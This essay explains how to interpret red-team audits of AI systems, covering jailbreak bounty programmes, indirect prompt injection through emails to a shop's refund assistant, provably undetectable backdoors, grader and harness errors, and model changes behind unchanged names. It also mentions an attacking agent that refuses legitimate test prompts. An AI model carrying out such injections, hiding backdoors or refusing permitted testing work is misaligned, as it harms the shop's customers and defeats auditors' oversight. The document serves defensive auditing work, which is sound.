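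The results of that competition give at least three success rates. About 3.4 per cent of attempts succeeded. The organisers' main measure, successes divided by user sessions, was 12.7 per cent. Every model eventually failed on every kind of forbidden behaviour, which is a rate of 100 per cent. A seller could accurately quote the first figure and a critic the last, so a report that gives an attack success rate has to define what counts as an attempt.

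Indirect prompt injection succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for direct attacks through the chat. The shop's testers therefore have good reason to spend more of their budget on the mailbox than on the chat window.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per behaviour, models broke their rules on 20 to 60 per cent of behaviours. After 10 to 100 attempts, most models had broken their rules on nearly all behaviours. These were the models of early 2025, and today's may resist better. But Zou and colleagues found little connection between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, so a deployer cannot assume that a newer model is safer.

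### Anthropic's classifier tests

A clean result can also depend on who is testing and for how long. In 2024 and early 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers that read a model's inputs and outputs and block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a private bounty programme that lasted about two months. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which here meant a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions.

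The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The participants submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get its AI system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on the company's website, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. In the first five days, no one got the system to answer all eight questions. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If the challenge had ended after five days, Anthropic could truthfully have announced that no one had succeeded.

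Any of several differences between the two tests could explain the result, so it does not show that the public was better at finding flaws than the invited testers. The prototype in the private programme refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, too much for a practical product, and Anthropic reworked the classifiers to refuse far less before the public test. The public also got an automated verdict on each answer, whereas the invited testers usually got one retry after feedback.

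The programmer Simon Willison objected to the goal itself because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. In nine of the 113 private reports, the jailbreak got answers to more than six of the ten questions at half detail, so his objection affects how a reader should interpret "no universal jailbreak". Sharma and colleagues reply, in effect, that someone without scientific training needs reliable help with nearly every step of making a weapon. Counting only universal jailbreaks is therefore reasonable for weapons, but it would be a bad standard for the shop, where a thief needs only one email to work.

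Anthropic has continued these tests. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked an earlier design again and then three redesigned systems. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if exploiting it made the system answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
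|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| First redesign | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Second redesign | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

Testers found no universal jailbreak in the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, or in the second redesign during the bounty programme. By the formula, 569,000 failed attempts would put the success rate below about one in 190,000. Yet expert testers working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks in that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Their attempts weren't a random sample from the same pool, so the formula didn't apply to them.

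### What outside testing cannot rule out

Some flaws cannot be found with any practical number of tests. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor that outside testers will not find. The backdoor changes the model's answer when the input carries a secret mark. In the paper's example, a bank pays another company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company could sell applicants a tiny change to their forms, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

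The proof uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can check without the key. The altered classifier behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. A tester without the key would have to forge one to trigger the backdoor, and cryptographers believe that no feasible amount of computing can do this. Even a tester who could query both the unaltered and altered classifiers would not find an input on which they disagree.

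The 3/n formula is misleading here because it limits only the chance that a tester's attempt succeeds. With a backdoor of this kind, that chance is practically zero for anyone without the key, while someone who has the key can succeed at will. Even after a million clean tests, the bank would still know nothing about whether the backdoor exists.

The theorem assumes a malicious trainer, a tester with limited computing power and a secure signature scheme. The result for outside testers applies to any classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result, in which even a tester who can read the weights and the training data finds no backdoor. That result holds only for certain simple training methods and under further assumptions about hard mathematical problems. Neither proof covers language models that write text, and neither gives any reason to think that a particular provider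 has planted a backdoor.

One remedy in the paper is for the trainer to prove that it ran the agreed training program with honestly chosen random numbers. Another is to add random noise to every input, which works only if the user knows a limit on how much a backdoored input differs from a normal one. The shop can do little of this with a model it rents, but the $200 limit in its refund code would still apply if the model had a backdoor.

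Outside tests also miss flaws in models from honest trainers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers who can only send inputs and read outputs have to guess which of a vast number of inputs matter, so they are likely to miss rare failures. Testers who have the weights can search for attacks more efficiently and can train the model a little further to check for hidden dangerous abilities. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have what they call outside-the-box access, which covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. These help auditors decide what to test and trace a fault to its cause.

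*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit, because its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. A test run in the chat window includes the filters and system prompt that apply to customers. A tester who studies the weights might find a weakness that no customer could reach.

The two positions are compatible. The shop wants to know whether a stranger with an email account can steal a refund, and an emailed attack tests this directly. A successful attack is convincing even to someone who hasn't seen the weights. But if a thousand attacks fail, the arguments of Casper and colleagues apply, because the shop is now drawing a conclusion about emails that nobody sent. They conclude that readers need to know what access the testers had before they can interpret the result. A finding of no flaws is stronger evidence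 from a team that had read the system prompt and the tool code than from one that had only a chat window.

### Errors in the test itself

A test can also find no flaw because the test itself was faulty, for example if the testers recorded a result incorrectly.

#### Random outputs

The shop's testers run each attack ten times because the model's answers vary, but ten runs can still miss a flaw. An attack that works 5 per cent of the time will fail all ten runs about 60 per cent of the time, and the testers will probably dismiss it. To bring the 95 per cent upper bound on a single attack's success rate below 1 per cent, they would need 299 failures in a row. At five messages an attempt, that is 1,495 messages, or about three-quarters of the daily allowance for one email address.

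The testers must therefore choose between trying many attacks a few times and trying a few attacks many times. A sensible compromise is to try many attacks first and then repeat the ones that nearly worked, such as an email that led the assistant to prepare a refund with the wrong order number. The report should give the number of runs for each attack, because "the attack failed" could mean that it failed once or 300 times.

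#### Automated graders

People cannot read hundreds of thousands of transcripts, so testers often have another model judge which attacks succeeded. After its public challenge, Anthropic found that its grader had refused to judge about 1 per cent of submissions, and 10 per cent on one question. It calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26 per cent of all submissions. At that rate, about eight verdicts in 3,000 tests would be wrong. The bound of 0.1 per cent corresponds to only three failures in 3,000 tests, so the grader's errors could be larger than the effect that the test is meant to rule out.

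Missed successes weaken the bound by a predictable amount. If a grader overlooks a fifth of the attacks that work, 3,000 clean verdicts are equivalent to only 2,400 tests, and the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.125 per cent. Systematically missing one kind of success is worse, because repeating the tests doesn't correct the error. For example, a grader that reads only English will miss an address given away in Polish however many times the test is run.

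Graders also count some failed attacks as successes. In Anthropic's private programme, testers got their best scores mainly by exploiting the grading rules. Some rephrased a forbidden question until it was nearly harmless, and others produced very long answers that happened to mention many of the points on the grader's list. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason. The shop's testers can check refunds more easily by looking in the refund log, but they would still need to judge whether the assistant had promised terms the shop doesn't offer.

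#### Testing software

The result also depends on the program that sends the attacks and collects the answers, often called a harness. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports a finding by the security company Lasso that the harness can influence red-teaming performance as much as the model does. This is plausible, because a harness that stops after one refusal will find less than one that retries, but the claim needs independent confirmation because Lasso is a vendor in this field.

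Some harnesses now let an AI agent choose and run the attacks. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes a case study by the security firm Dreadnode, in which one operator ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours, with a reported success rate of 85 per cent. The model Kimi 2.5 was both attacker and judge, so an error about what counts as a successful attack could have affected both roles. Llama Scout was a mid-size model from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models.

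Dreadnode's Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the attacking agent sometimes refuses to prepare a legitimate test because it classifies the request as harmful. If the software records this as "no failure found", the target gets credit for resisting an attack it never received. Dheekonda also said that nobody had formally compared the agent with expert human testers, and that skilled people still do better on unfamiliar weaknesses and long chains of reasoning. Running many automated tests therefore can't replace a few days of an expert's time.

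#### Test environments

A test can find no flaw because a badly configured environment kept the attacks from reaching the model. Suppose someone sets up the shop's staging copy with the mailbox search switched off. The testers send 500 hostile emails, the model reads none of them, and the report records 500 failed attacks. To guard against this, the testers could first send a harmless email containing an unusual phrase and check that the assistant can repeat the phrase when someone asks about that message.

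An apparent universal jailbreak reported in Anthropic's private programme came from a mistake in the software around the classifiers. The mistake let through up to 128 tokens (pieces of words) after a classifier had flagged the answer. The researchers did not count this as a failure of the classifiers, which was right for a study of classifiers. It would be a serious finding in an audit of a deployed system, because a customer could have used those tokens whichever part of the system was at fault.

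### Run records and later notification

A fault in the test may be discovered months after the client has received the report. A columnist in SC Media asked in 2026 whether the testing firm could then tell which clients' tests the fault had affected, and proposed that testers keep a dated record of every run.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Environment and testing software | Staging copy, build 41; harness, version 1.3 |
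| Network access actually in force | The model provider's address only |
| Permitted targets | Chat window, test mailbox, payment simulator |
| Model and safeguards | The provider's model at its named version; system prompt 14; the shop's filters on |
| Shared or separate environment | Separate; no other client used it |
| Date | 4 June |
| Evidence | Reference number of the stored transcript and refund log |

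The second field matters because a contract can promise an isolated environment that turns out to have an internet connection. Unlike a copy of the contract, a record of the settings in force would help expose the mistake.

The columnist also wants two changes to contracts. Testing firms usually have to notify a client about an incident in that client's own engagement. Under the proposal, they would also have to notify the client of a serious fault in any environment or shared service that the client's runs had used, even if the fault was found during someone else's test. The client could then ask the firm to check those past runs against the faulty configuration and report the result. Anthropic did a similar review of its own runs after the summer's incidents, checking more than 141,000 evaluation runs and finding three cases in which models had reached real systems. A small client can do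 this only if the testing firm has kept the records.

The proposal is one commentator's opinion, and nobody has shown how well it works. Recording the fields seems to take little effort, since software can log most of them automatically. Storage is harder, because transcripts may contain working attacks or customers' data, and the firm has to protect them for as long as it keeps them.

The list is also mainly about containment, so it omits several facts a reader needs to judge a clean result. The shop should ask for the number of runs of each attack, the model's sampling settings, the version of the grader, and the number of attacks the testing software refused or failed to send. With these, another team could recalculate the bound or notice that the mailbox tests never reached the model.

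### The case for testing

Defenders of testing can accept all these limits and still argue that it is worth paying for. Their simplest argument is that it finds real flaws. When Anthropic's researchers attacked their older classifiers again, they found two unanticipated kinds of weakness, which led them to build a classifier that reads each answer together with the question. A participant's attempt to win a prize exposed the faulty software that leaked 128 tokens. Neither discovery depended on proving that nothing else was wrong.

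Testing followed by repairs can also make an attack harder. Suppose the shop blocks any sender after 20 suspicious emails. If each email has a 5 per cent chance of working, the thief succeeds before the block about 64 per cent of the time. If repairs reduce the chance to 0.1 per cent, he succeeds about 2 per cent of the time. He can open more email accounts, but each one takes effort and gives the fraud team another chance to notice him. The flaw still exists, but one that takes an average of 1,000 attempts to exploit is much less useful to a thief when someone is watching.

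The gain can be larger when an attacker has to succeed several times. Sharma and colleagues sketch a process in which the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting all the answers in a ten-step process is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent. They offer this as an illustration, since it treats the steps as independent, and an attacker who has learned how to get one answer may find the next one easier.

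The recorded hours give a rough idea of how much work an attack takes. The people who found the four universal jailbreaks in the previous generation of Anthropic's classifiers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The only one found in the first redesign took 100 hours. A single case is weak evidence of an improvement. A hundred hours of skilled work would deter many people acting alone, but not a well-funded group.

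Tests can also compare systems, provided that each gets the same testers, time, access and definition of success. Ranking two products requires enough failures to compare their rates, so a test in which neither fails cannot rank them. Cunningham and colleagues describe their final system as the most robust they tested, based on one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the second redesign's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced 1.7 such vulnerabilities on average. If attempts were independent, testers would have found one or none about 48 per cent of the time even if the final system were no better than the second redesign. The final system may well be more robust, but Anthropic would need several times as many attempts to show it.

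## How later changes to the system affect the result

An audit result describes the audited configuration, which is the exact versions and settings that the testers attacked. The shop changes that configuration as soon as it fixes the problems they found. Its provider, its customers and strangers who send it email also change other parts of the system without the shop's permission.

A later change to the system can make a finding wrong in either direction. A hostile email that worked in March may fail in May because the model has been replaced, and one that failed in March may now work. The second case is worse because the shop can lose money to an attack it believes is harmless, while the first wastes an engineer's afternoon on a problem that no longer exists.

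| What changes | Who changes it | Can the shop see it? | Findings it can overturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's model | The provider | Usually when a new version comes out, less often when the provider alters its servers | Any result that depends on what the model wrote, including attack success rates |
| Provider's filters and monitoring | The provider | Rarely | Failed attacks that a filter stopped; successful attacks that a new filter would stop |
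| System prompt | The shop's developers | Yes, if they number the versions | Resistance to injected instructions; promises about returns |
| The shop's own filters | The shop or a software vendor | Yes, unless the vendor updates them remotely | The same findings as for the provider's filters |
| Tools and permissions | The shop | Yes | How much harm an attack can do |
| Retrieved content | Staff, customers and anyone who sends an email | Only in part | Leaks of data; resistance to indirect prompt injection |
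| Users | Nobody in particular | Partly, through logs | How often ordinary use goes wrong |
| Attackers' knowledge | Researchers and criminals | Only when someone publishes it | "The testers found no successful attack" |

The same system prompt can have a different effect after other parts of the system change. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, when the company released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, it also changed how its interface handles the field that carries a developer's top-level instructions. A shop that moved to that model and kept version 14 of its prompt would still have to test whether the assistant followed it.

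New permissions change the severity of old findings. Suppose testers found that an emailed instruction could make a shop's assistant end its replies with a joke. They would probably have rated this trivial. If the shop later lets the assistant cancel orders, a stranger may be able to use the same weakness to cancel orders.

Retrieved content changes even when no developer modifies the system, because the mailbox receives new emails every hour. Ajayi warns that hosted models, moderation systems, tools and retrieval sources may change without any action by the client, and limits his results to the versions and times on record.

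An audit's clean results can lose value even if the system never changes. Suppose a shop has its email assistant tested in March and changes nothing afterward, and in April a researcher publishes a new way of hiding instructions in an email. The assistant would be as resistant to attack as before, but the shop would have less reason to think it resistant, because the testers tried only the attacks they could think of in March. Any flaws they demonstrated would still be there, but the tests that found no flaws would be weaker evidence of security.

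### Aliases, pinned versions and retirement dates

The shop's software specifies a model by name each time it calls the provider. The name can be an alias, which the provider may later point at a different model, or a pinned version, which the provider intends to keep unchanged. For example, OpenAI lists both the alias "gpt-4o" and the pinned version "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", whose date identifies one snapshot.

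Some aliases switch to new models often. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to a recent model from its ChatGPT service, and the changelog records new snapshots on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. The longest gap was 62 days, so an audit report valid for 90 days would still have been in force each time the alias switched to a new model. OpenAI says it will keep updating the alias and recommends other models for products in use.

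A shop that pins its model avoids unexpected model changes, but it also misses the provider's improvements, which may include better resistance to injected instructions. It will eventually have to switch, because providers retire old models. OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" once it has announced the retirement and "shutdown" when the model stops accepting ordinary requests. Notice periods vary. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists about six months' notice for three image models (2 June to 1 December 2026) and about three months for two older chat models (8 May to 10 August).

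The shop's results for the pinned model can apply to its live assistant only until the provider shuts that model down. Testing the replacement early is sensible, though the provider may change which model it recommends. In June OpenAI recommended "gpt-image-2" as the successor to one of the retiring image models, and by November it recommended two newer models.

A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later, without renaming them, fixed a fault that had made both worse at understanding images. It advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations, and an auditor should do the same. If the shop's customers upload photographs of broken kettles, an instruction hidden in a photograph might have failed on 23 September because the model could hardly read it, but worked on 26 September, after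 the fix.

### Evidence of changes behind an unchanged name

In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew wide attention to changes in deployed models with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* They gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same questions and found, among other things, that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that OpenAI had openly presented these as different versions. The study is therefore good evidence that an update can make a model worse at some tasks, but not that OpenAI changed a model secretly.

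Anthropic documented changes that nobody had intended. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in August and September of that year:

- From 5 August, some requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first. A routine change on 29 August sent more traffic the wrong way, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16 per cent.
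- A wrong setting on 25 August occasionally made unlikely tokens likely, so that a user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the answer.
- New code for choosing tokens, also from 25 August, exposed a fault in a compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions). The system sometimes dropped the most probable token altogether.

Customers had requested the right model by name throughout. The effects differed between platforms, so two customers using the same model on the same day could have had quite different experiences. On Amazon's cloud service, misdirected requests peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 traffic. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic denies that it ever lowers quality to cope with demand,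 and has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

These faults affected quality, and Anthropic does not report whether they made its models easier to attack. They still matter to an auditor because a test on 31 August could have measured the faulty service, and a customer reading the results in October would have had no way to know that.

Chauvin and colleagues looked for such changes from outside. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the addresses where companies serve particular models. They recorded log probabilities, which indicate the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. These vary slightly even between identical requests, so the researchers compared the averages of adjacent 24-hour periods and flagged only very large jumps.

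The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public, which users might have expected to be the most stable because anyone can keep a copy of the original. When the researchers asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The 37 changes are therefore unconfirmed, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware.

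Monitoring of OpenAI's 19 endpoints for a combined 6.9 years detected no change. By the reasoning behind the 3/n formula, this is compatible with up to about 0.43 detectable changes per endpoint per year, if changes occur independently. The result is reassuring about OpenAI in 2025, but it does not apply to companies that host other people's models.

#### Substituted models

A company can also advertise one model and serve another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution, whether or not it is deliberate, and gives the example of replacing a model with 70 billion parameters with one that has 8 billion. The smaller model is cheaper to run, so a dishonest company would have a motive.

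"Shadow APIs" are unofficial resellers that offer access to well-known models, often in countries where the provider does not sell it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found that 187 academic papers had used 17 of these services. Eleven of the 24 endpoints they tested at three popular resellers failed a fingerprinting test, which compares a model's answers to selected questions with those of known models. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent correctly through the official service and about 37 per cent through each of the three resellers.

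Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match supports a suspicion but does not prove which model answered or that the reseller meant to deceive. An endpoint that passes may also switch models the next day. Harmfulness scores ranged from somewhat below the official model's to nearly twice as high. If the shop's testers saved money by running their attacks through such a reseller, they might report flaws that the real assistant does not have, or miss some that it does.

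A dishonest company could make a model substitution harder to notice by using a cheaper model for only a tenth of its answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The auditor collects 200 answers and uses a local copy of the advertised model to score how surprising each one is. Honest hosts choose different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together, so the test first corrects for a shift in the whole batch and then counts the answers that still have unusual scores.

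The test detected the substitution of a tenth of the answers at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings, but never in one of the other three. Its false-alarm rate on 26 apparently honest endpoints was at most 6.9 per cent. The researchers created the substitutions by mixing answers, so the results don't measure how often companies cheat. The test also needs the advertised model's weights, which the shop cannot get from its provider.

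For customers who buy directly from a large provider, an announced update or an accidental fault is a more realistic worry than secret substitution. Customers who use a reseller have more reason to check for substitution.

### How a change-detection test works

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group behind the log-probability study, presents B3IT, a test that needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model changes which one is more likely.

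A model gives every possible token *i* a score *z*ᵢ and chooses among the tokens with probabilities

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the choice varies. Suppose the tokens "blue" and "green" are tied, and an update raises the score of "blue" by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "blue" rises from 50 to about 50.25 per cent, which nobody would notice without a huge number of requests. At a temperature of 0.001, the odds become e¹⁰ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1, and "green" practically disappears.

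The test has five steps:

1. Send the model many very short prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature. Most produce the same first token every time. Keep the ones that do not, which the researchers call border inputs.
2. Choose five border inputs and send each one 50 times. Record how often each token appears, for example "blue" and "green" in half the answers each.
3. Later, perhaps once a day, send each of the five prompts three more times.
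4. For each prompt, add up the differences between the old and new shares of every token and divide by two. If all three new answers are "blue", the distance is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5.
5. Average the five distances and look for a lasting rise. In live monitoring, the researchers counted a change when the average had stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then stayed above it for as long.

The test uses several prompts because agreement among three answers to one prompt is weak evidence of a change. If nothing has changed and the two tokens are still tied, all three answers will agree a quarter of the time by chance. The probability that this happens for all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1 per cent.

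Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints this way for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public records confirmed one of them, showing that on 29 January the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. Customers who had not read the notice were still requesting the old model. At the prices of these mostly cheap models, hourly monitoring would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

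The shop can learn from an alarm that something changed, but not what changed or whether attacks have become easier. The test also doesn't work on every endpoint. The researchers found border inputs on 78 per cent of 131 endpoints, and they could not use endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because those don't show the first token.

Newer models may be harder to monitor. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature or return log probabilities. The shop therefore could not set the low temperature that B3IT relies on, or use the earlier method, which needs log probabilities. It would have to depend on the provider's notices and its own attack tests.

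### A dated example

Suppose the shop had commissioned its audit for 1 to 12 March instead of June, and that its assistant called its model through an alias. On 20 April the provider pointed the alias at a new model. On 5 May the shop gave the assistant a tool for sending emails so that it could confirm refunds in writing. On 1 June the shop's owner showed the March report to a retail chain that was thinking of buying the business.

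The table lists six invented findings from March and what the two changes did to them.

| Finding on 12 March | After the new model, 20 April | After the email tool, 5 May | Status on 1 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund code never paid more than $200 at a time | No effect | No effect | Stands while refund tool 2.1 is in use |
| 330 runs of hostile emails triggered no wrong refund | Nobody has attacked the new model | Still unknown | Out of date; repeat the test |
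| Customers could read other people's orders in the chat; the shop corrected the lookup code and the testers verified it | No effect | The assistant might email an order to the wrong person | Stands for the chat only |
| The assistant promised a 90-day return window in four of ten runs | The rate may have changed | The promise may now go out in writing | Treat as an open flaw |
| The testers found no way to send a customer's address to a stranger | Nobody has attacked the new model | The assistant has a new way to send data out | No longer supported; test first |
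| The message limit kept the provider's charges below $500 a day | Longer answers could raise the bill | An exchange with an automatic reply could go round in circles | Calculate and test again |

Only the finding about the refund code still holds without qualification, because it does not depend on the model or the list of tools. The report is still an accurate account of the March test. The chain would be mistaken only if it read the report as a description of the June assistant, and the shop would encourage that mistake by handing over the report without mentioning the two changes.

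Pinning the model would have prevented the April change and kept the email results much more applicable, but it would not have stopped the shop from adding the email tool. If the developers knew in March that the tool was coming, the simplest remedy would have been to postpone the audit until after 5 May.

With a week to spare before the meeting, the shop could pay for a short retest. The testers should first check whether a hostile email could make the assistant send a customer's address to a stranger, because this route is new and could do serious harm. They could then repeat the 330 runs on the new model.

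### What a fix verification covers

When the testers verify fixes, they record the results in the retest letter. This verification covers only the flaws they reported and does not renew the rest of the audit.

Ajayi distinguishes a repair that the owner claims to have made from a "resolved" finding. A finding is resolved only after someone independent has retried the original attack, tried to get around the repair and tested for new faults. If the owner has only made the attack harder or less damaging, the finding is "mitigated". If the owner decides to leave the problem unfixed, an authorised person accepts the risk and sets a date for reviewing it. Verification is optional in Ajayi's method, so a final report may include repairs that nobody has checked.

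Attempts to get around the repair matter most when the repair is a sentence in the system prompt. If the developers respond to the email theft by telling the model to ignore instructions in emails, the original email may fail, but a reworded one may still work. A rule in the refund code would not have this weakness. Ajayi says prompt instructions should not be presented as a substitute for access control.

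As in the original audit, testers need to repeat an attack to check a repair, and the number of runs they need depends on how often the attack worked before. Ten failed attempts in a row are decent evidence of a repair if the attack used to work 30 per cent of the time. If it used to work only 10 per cent of the time, testers need 29 failed attempts in a row for 95 per cent confidence.

Repairs made after an audit also change the system. If a shop fixes a flaw by adding a sentence to its assistant's prompt, version 14 of the prompt becomes version 15, but the testers ran all their other attacks on version 14. After ten repairs, the assistant may be safer than the one in the report, but nobody has tested the repaired version as a whole.

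### Four ways to keep a result current

The simplest remedy is a fixed expiry date, after which nobody should rely on the report. It is easy to understand, and it is the only one of the four remedies that accounts for attackers' progress when nothing else has happened. But the date has little to do with when the system changes. A one-year report on the shop's assistant would still have been valid for more than nine months after the alias moved. The shop's audit takes 20 person-days, so renewing it quarterly would take 80 person-days a year instead of 20. The AIUC-1 standard for AI agents already calls for quarterly tests.

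The shop could instead retest after events such as a new model, a new tool, wider permissions or an incident. It would then spend its money where the risk has changed. If the alias moved about every 51 days, as "chat-latest" did between June and November, the shop would need seven retests a year. At three person-days each, they would cost about as much as another full audit. This approach works only for changes that somebody notices. Anthropic's faults in August 2025 would not have prompted a retest unless the shop had been running a detection test. The shop may also be tempted to call a new tool "minor" when a retest would delay its launch.

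Continuous automated testing runs attacks on a schedule or after every update. ASAPP, which sells AI for customer service, has launched this kind of testing for its own systems. The service screens for more than 50 types of vulnerability and tracks the attack success rate for each model update, according to Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems*. The article is close to a vendor's announcement and gives no results.

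At five messages per attack, the shop's allowance of 2,000 messages a day would let software replay all 400 of the testers' attacks every night, which no team of people would do. An attack that works 10 per cent of the time would have about a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 30 nights.

However, automated retests mostly repeat known attacks, so they are good at catching old flaws that have returned but poor at finding new ones. The shop's 400 attacks date from before the email tool, and none of them tries to make the assistant send an email. The assistant could pass every nightly test while a stranger used the tool to collect customers' addresses. Someone has to add new attacks whenever the system changes, which makes the method less automatic and more expensive than it looks.

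Brundage and colleagues propose that each conclusion carry validity conditions, stated facts that must remain true for it to hold. When a condition fails, the conclusion lapses or drops to a lower grade until someone reviews it. They would check slow-moving matters such as company governance once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they occur, and automatically monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as settings and interface behaviour.

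The March report might have included these conditions:

| Conclusion | Holds while |
|---|---|
| No refund exceeds $200 | Refund tool 2.1 is in use |
| The hostile emails tested do not trigger wrong refunds | The model, system prompt 14, mailbox search 3.2 and the filters are unchanged |
| The attacks tested do not send addresses to strangers | All of the above hold and the assistant has no tools other than order lookup, mailbox search and refunds |

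The second and third conclusions would have lapsed on 20 April, and the buyer could have seen this in June by comparing the report with a list of current versions. The conclusion about the refund limit would have stayed in force. This is the main advantage over an expiry date, which ends every conclusion on the same day.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change must be to require a new review, and they warn auditors against overreacting. The audited company would soon stop paying attention if every punctuation fix in the system prompt invalidated a conclusion, but counting only "major" changes would let the company decide which changes were major. Brundage and colleagues point to security certification and aviation, where organisations must already correct or report changes that affect their approval, but AI systems may change much more often.

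The proposal has other weak points. Testers cannot write a condition for a change they did not foresee, and an unannounced change at the provider breaks a condition without anyone knowing. A new attack technique can make the result outdated without breaking any condition in the table. Monitoring can also be expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that the basic level of audit for a company building the most advanced models would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that the highest levels, with continuous access, would cost several million dollars a year. The shop needs much less, mainly a dated list of versions and an employee to compare it with the report.

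| Remedy | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | A full audit every period | Changes before the date |
| Retests on triggers | A short test after each listed event | Changes nobody notices or admits to |
| Continuous automated testing | Messages, software and people to update the attacks | Attacks that are not on the list |
| Validity conditions | Records and monitoring | Conditions nobody thought of; new attacks |

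A sensible minimum for the shop would be conditions on each conclusion and a one-year expiry date. The conditions cover changes to the assistant, and the expiry date limits how long the shop relies on what testers knew in March. If the shop insists on using an alias, nightly replays are worth adding.

### Two legal treatments of change

Lawmakers have faced the same question about products that need approval before sale. The EU's AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after a system has gone on the market or into service that its provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and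 puts it on the market or into service under its own name, so it need not be the company that trained the model.

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Another company that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become subject to the provider's legal duties.

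The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers seek approval in advance for changes to their devices. Congress gave it explicit authority to do this in December 2022. For a device that uses AI, the manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed method.

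Both the European and American rules require less for changes that were planned and assessed beforehand. The European rule on substantial modifications avoids reassessing minor updates, but the company has to judge whether an unplanned change affects compliance, and it has a reason to say no. The American change plan settles more of these questions in advance, but the manufacturer has to design its tests before it knows exactly what the new version will look like, and unforeseen changes may still need a new application. Neither rule covers a new attack on an unaltered system, which regulators have to handle through other duties, such as monitoring products after sale.

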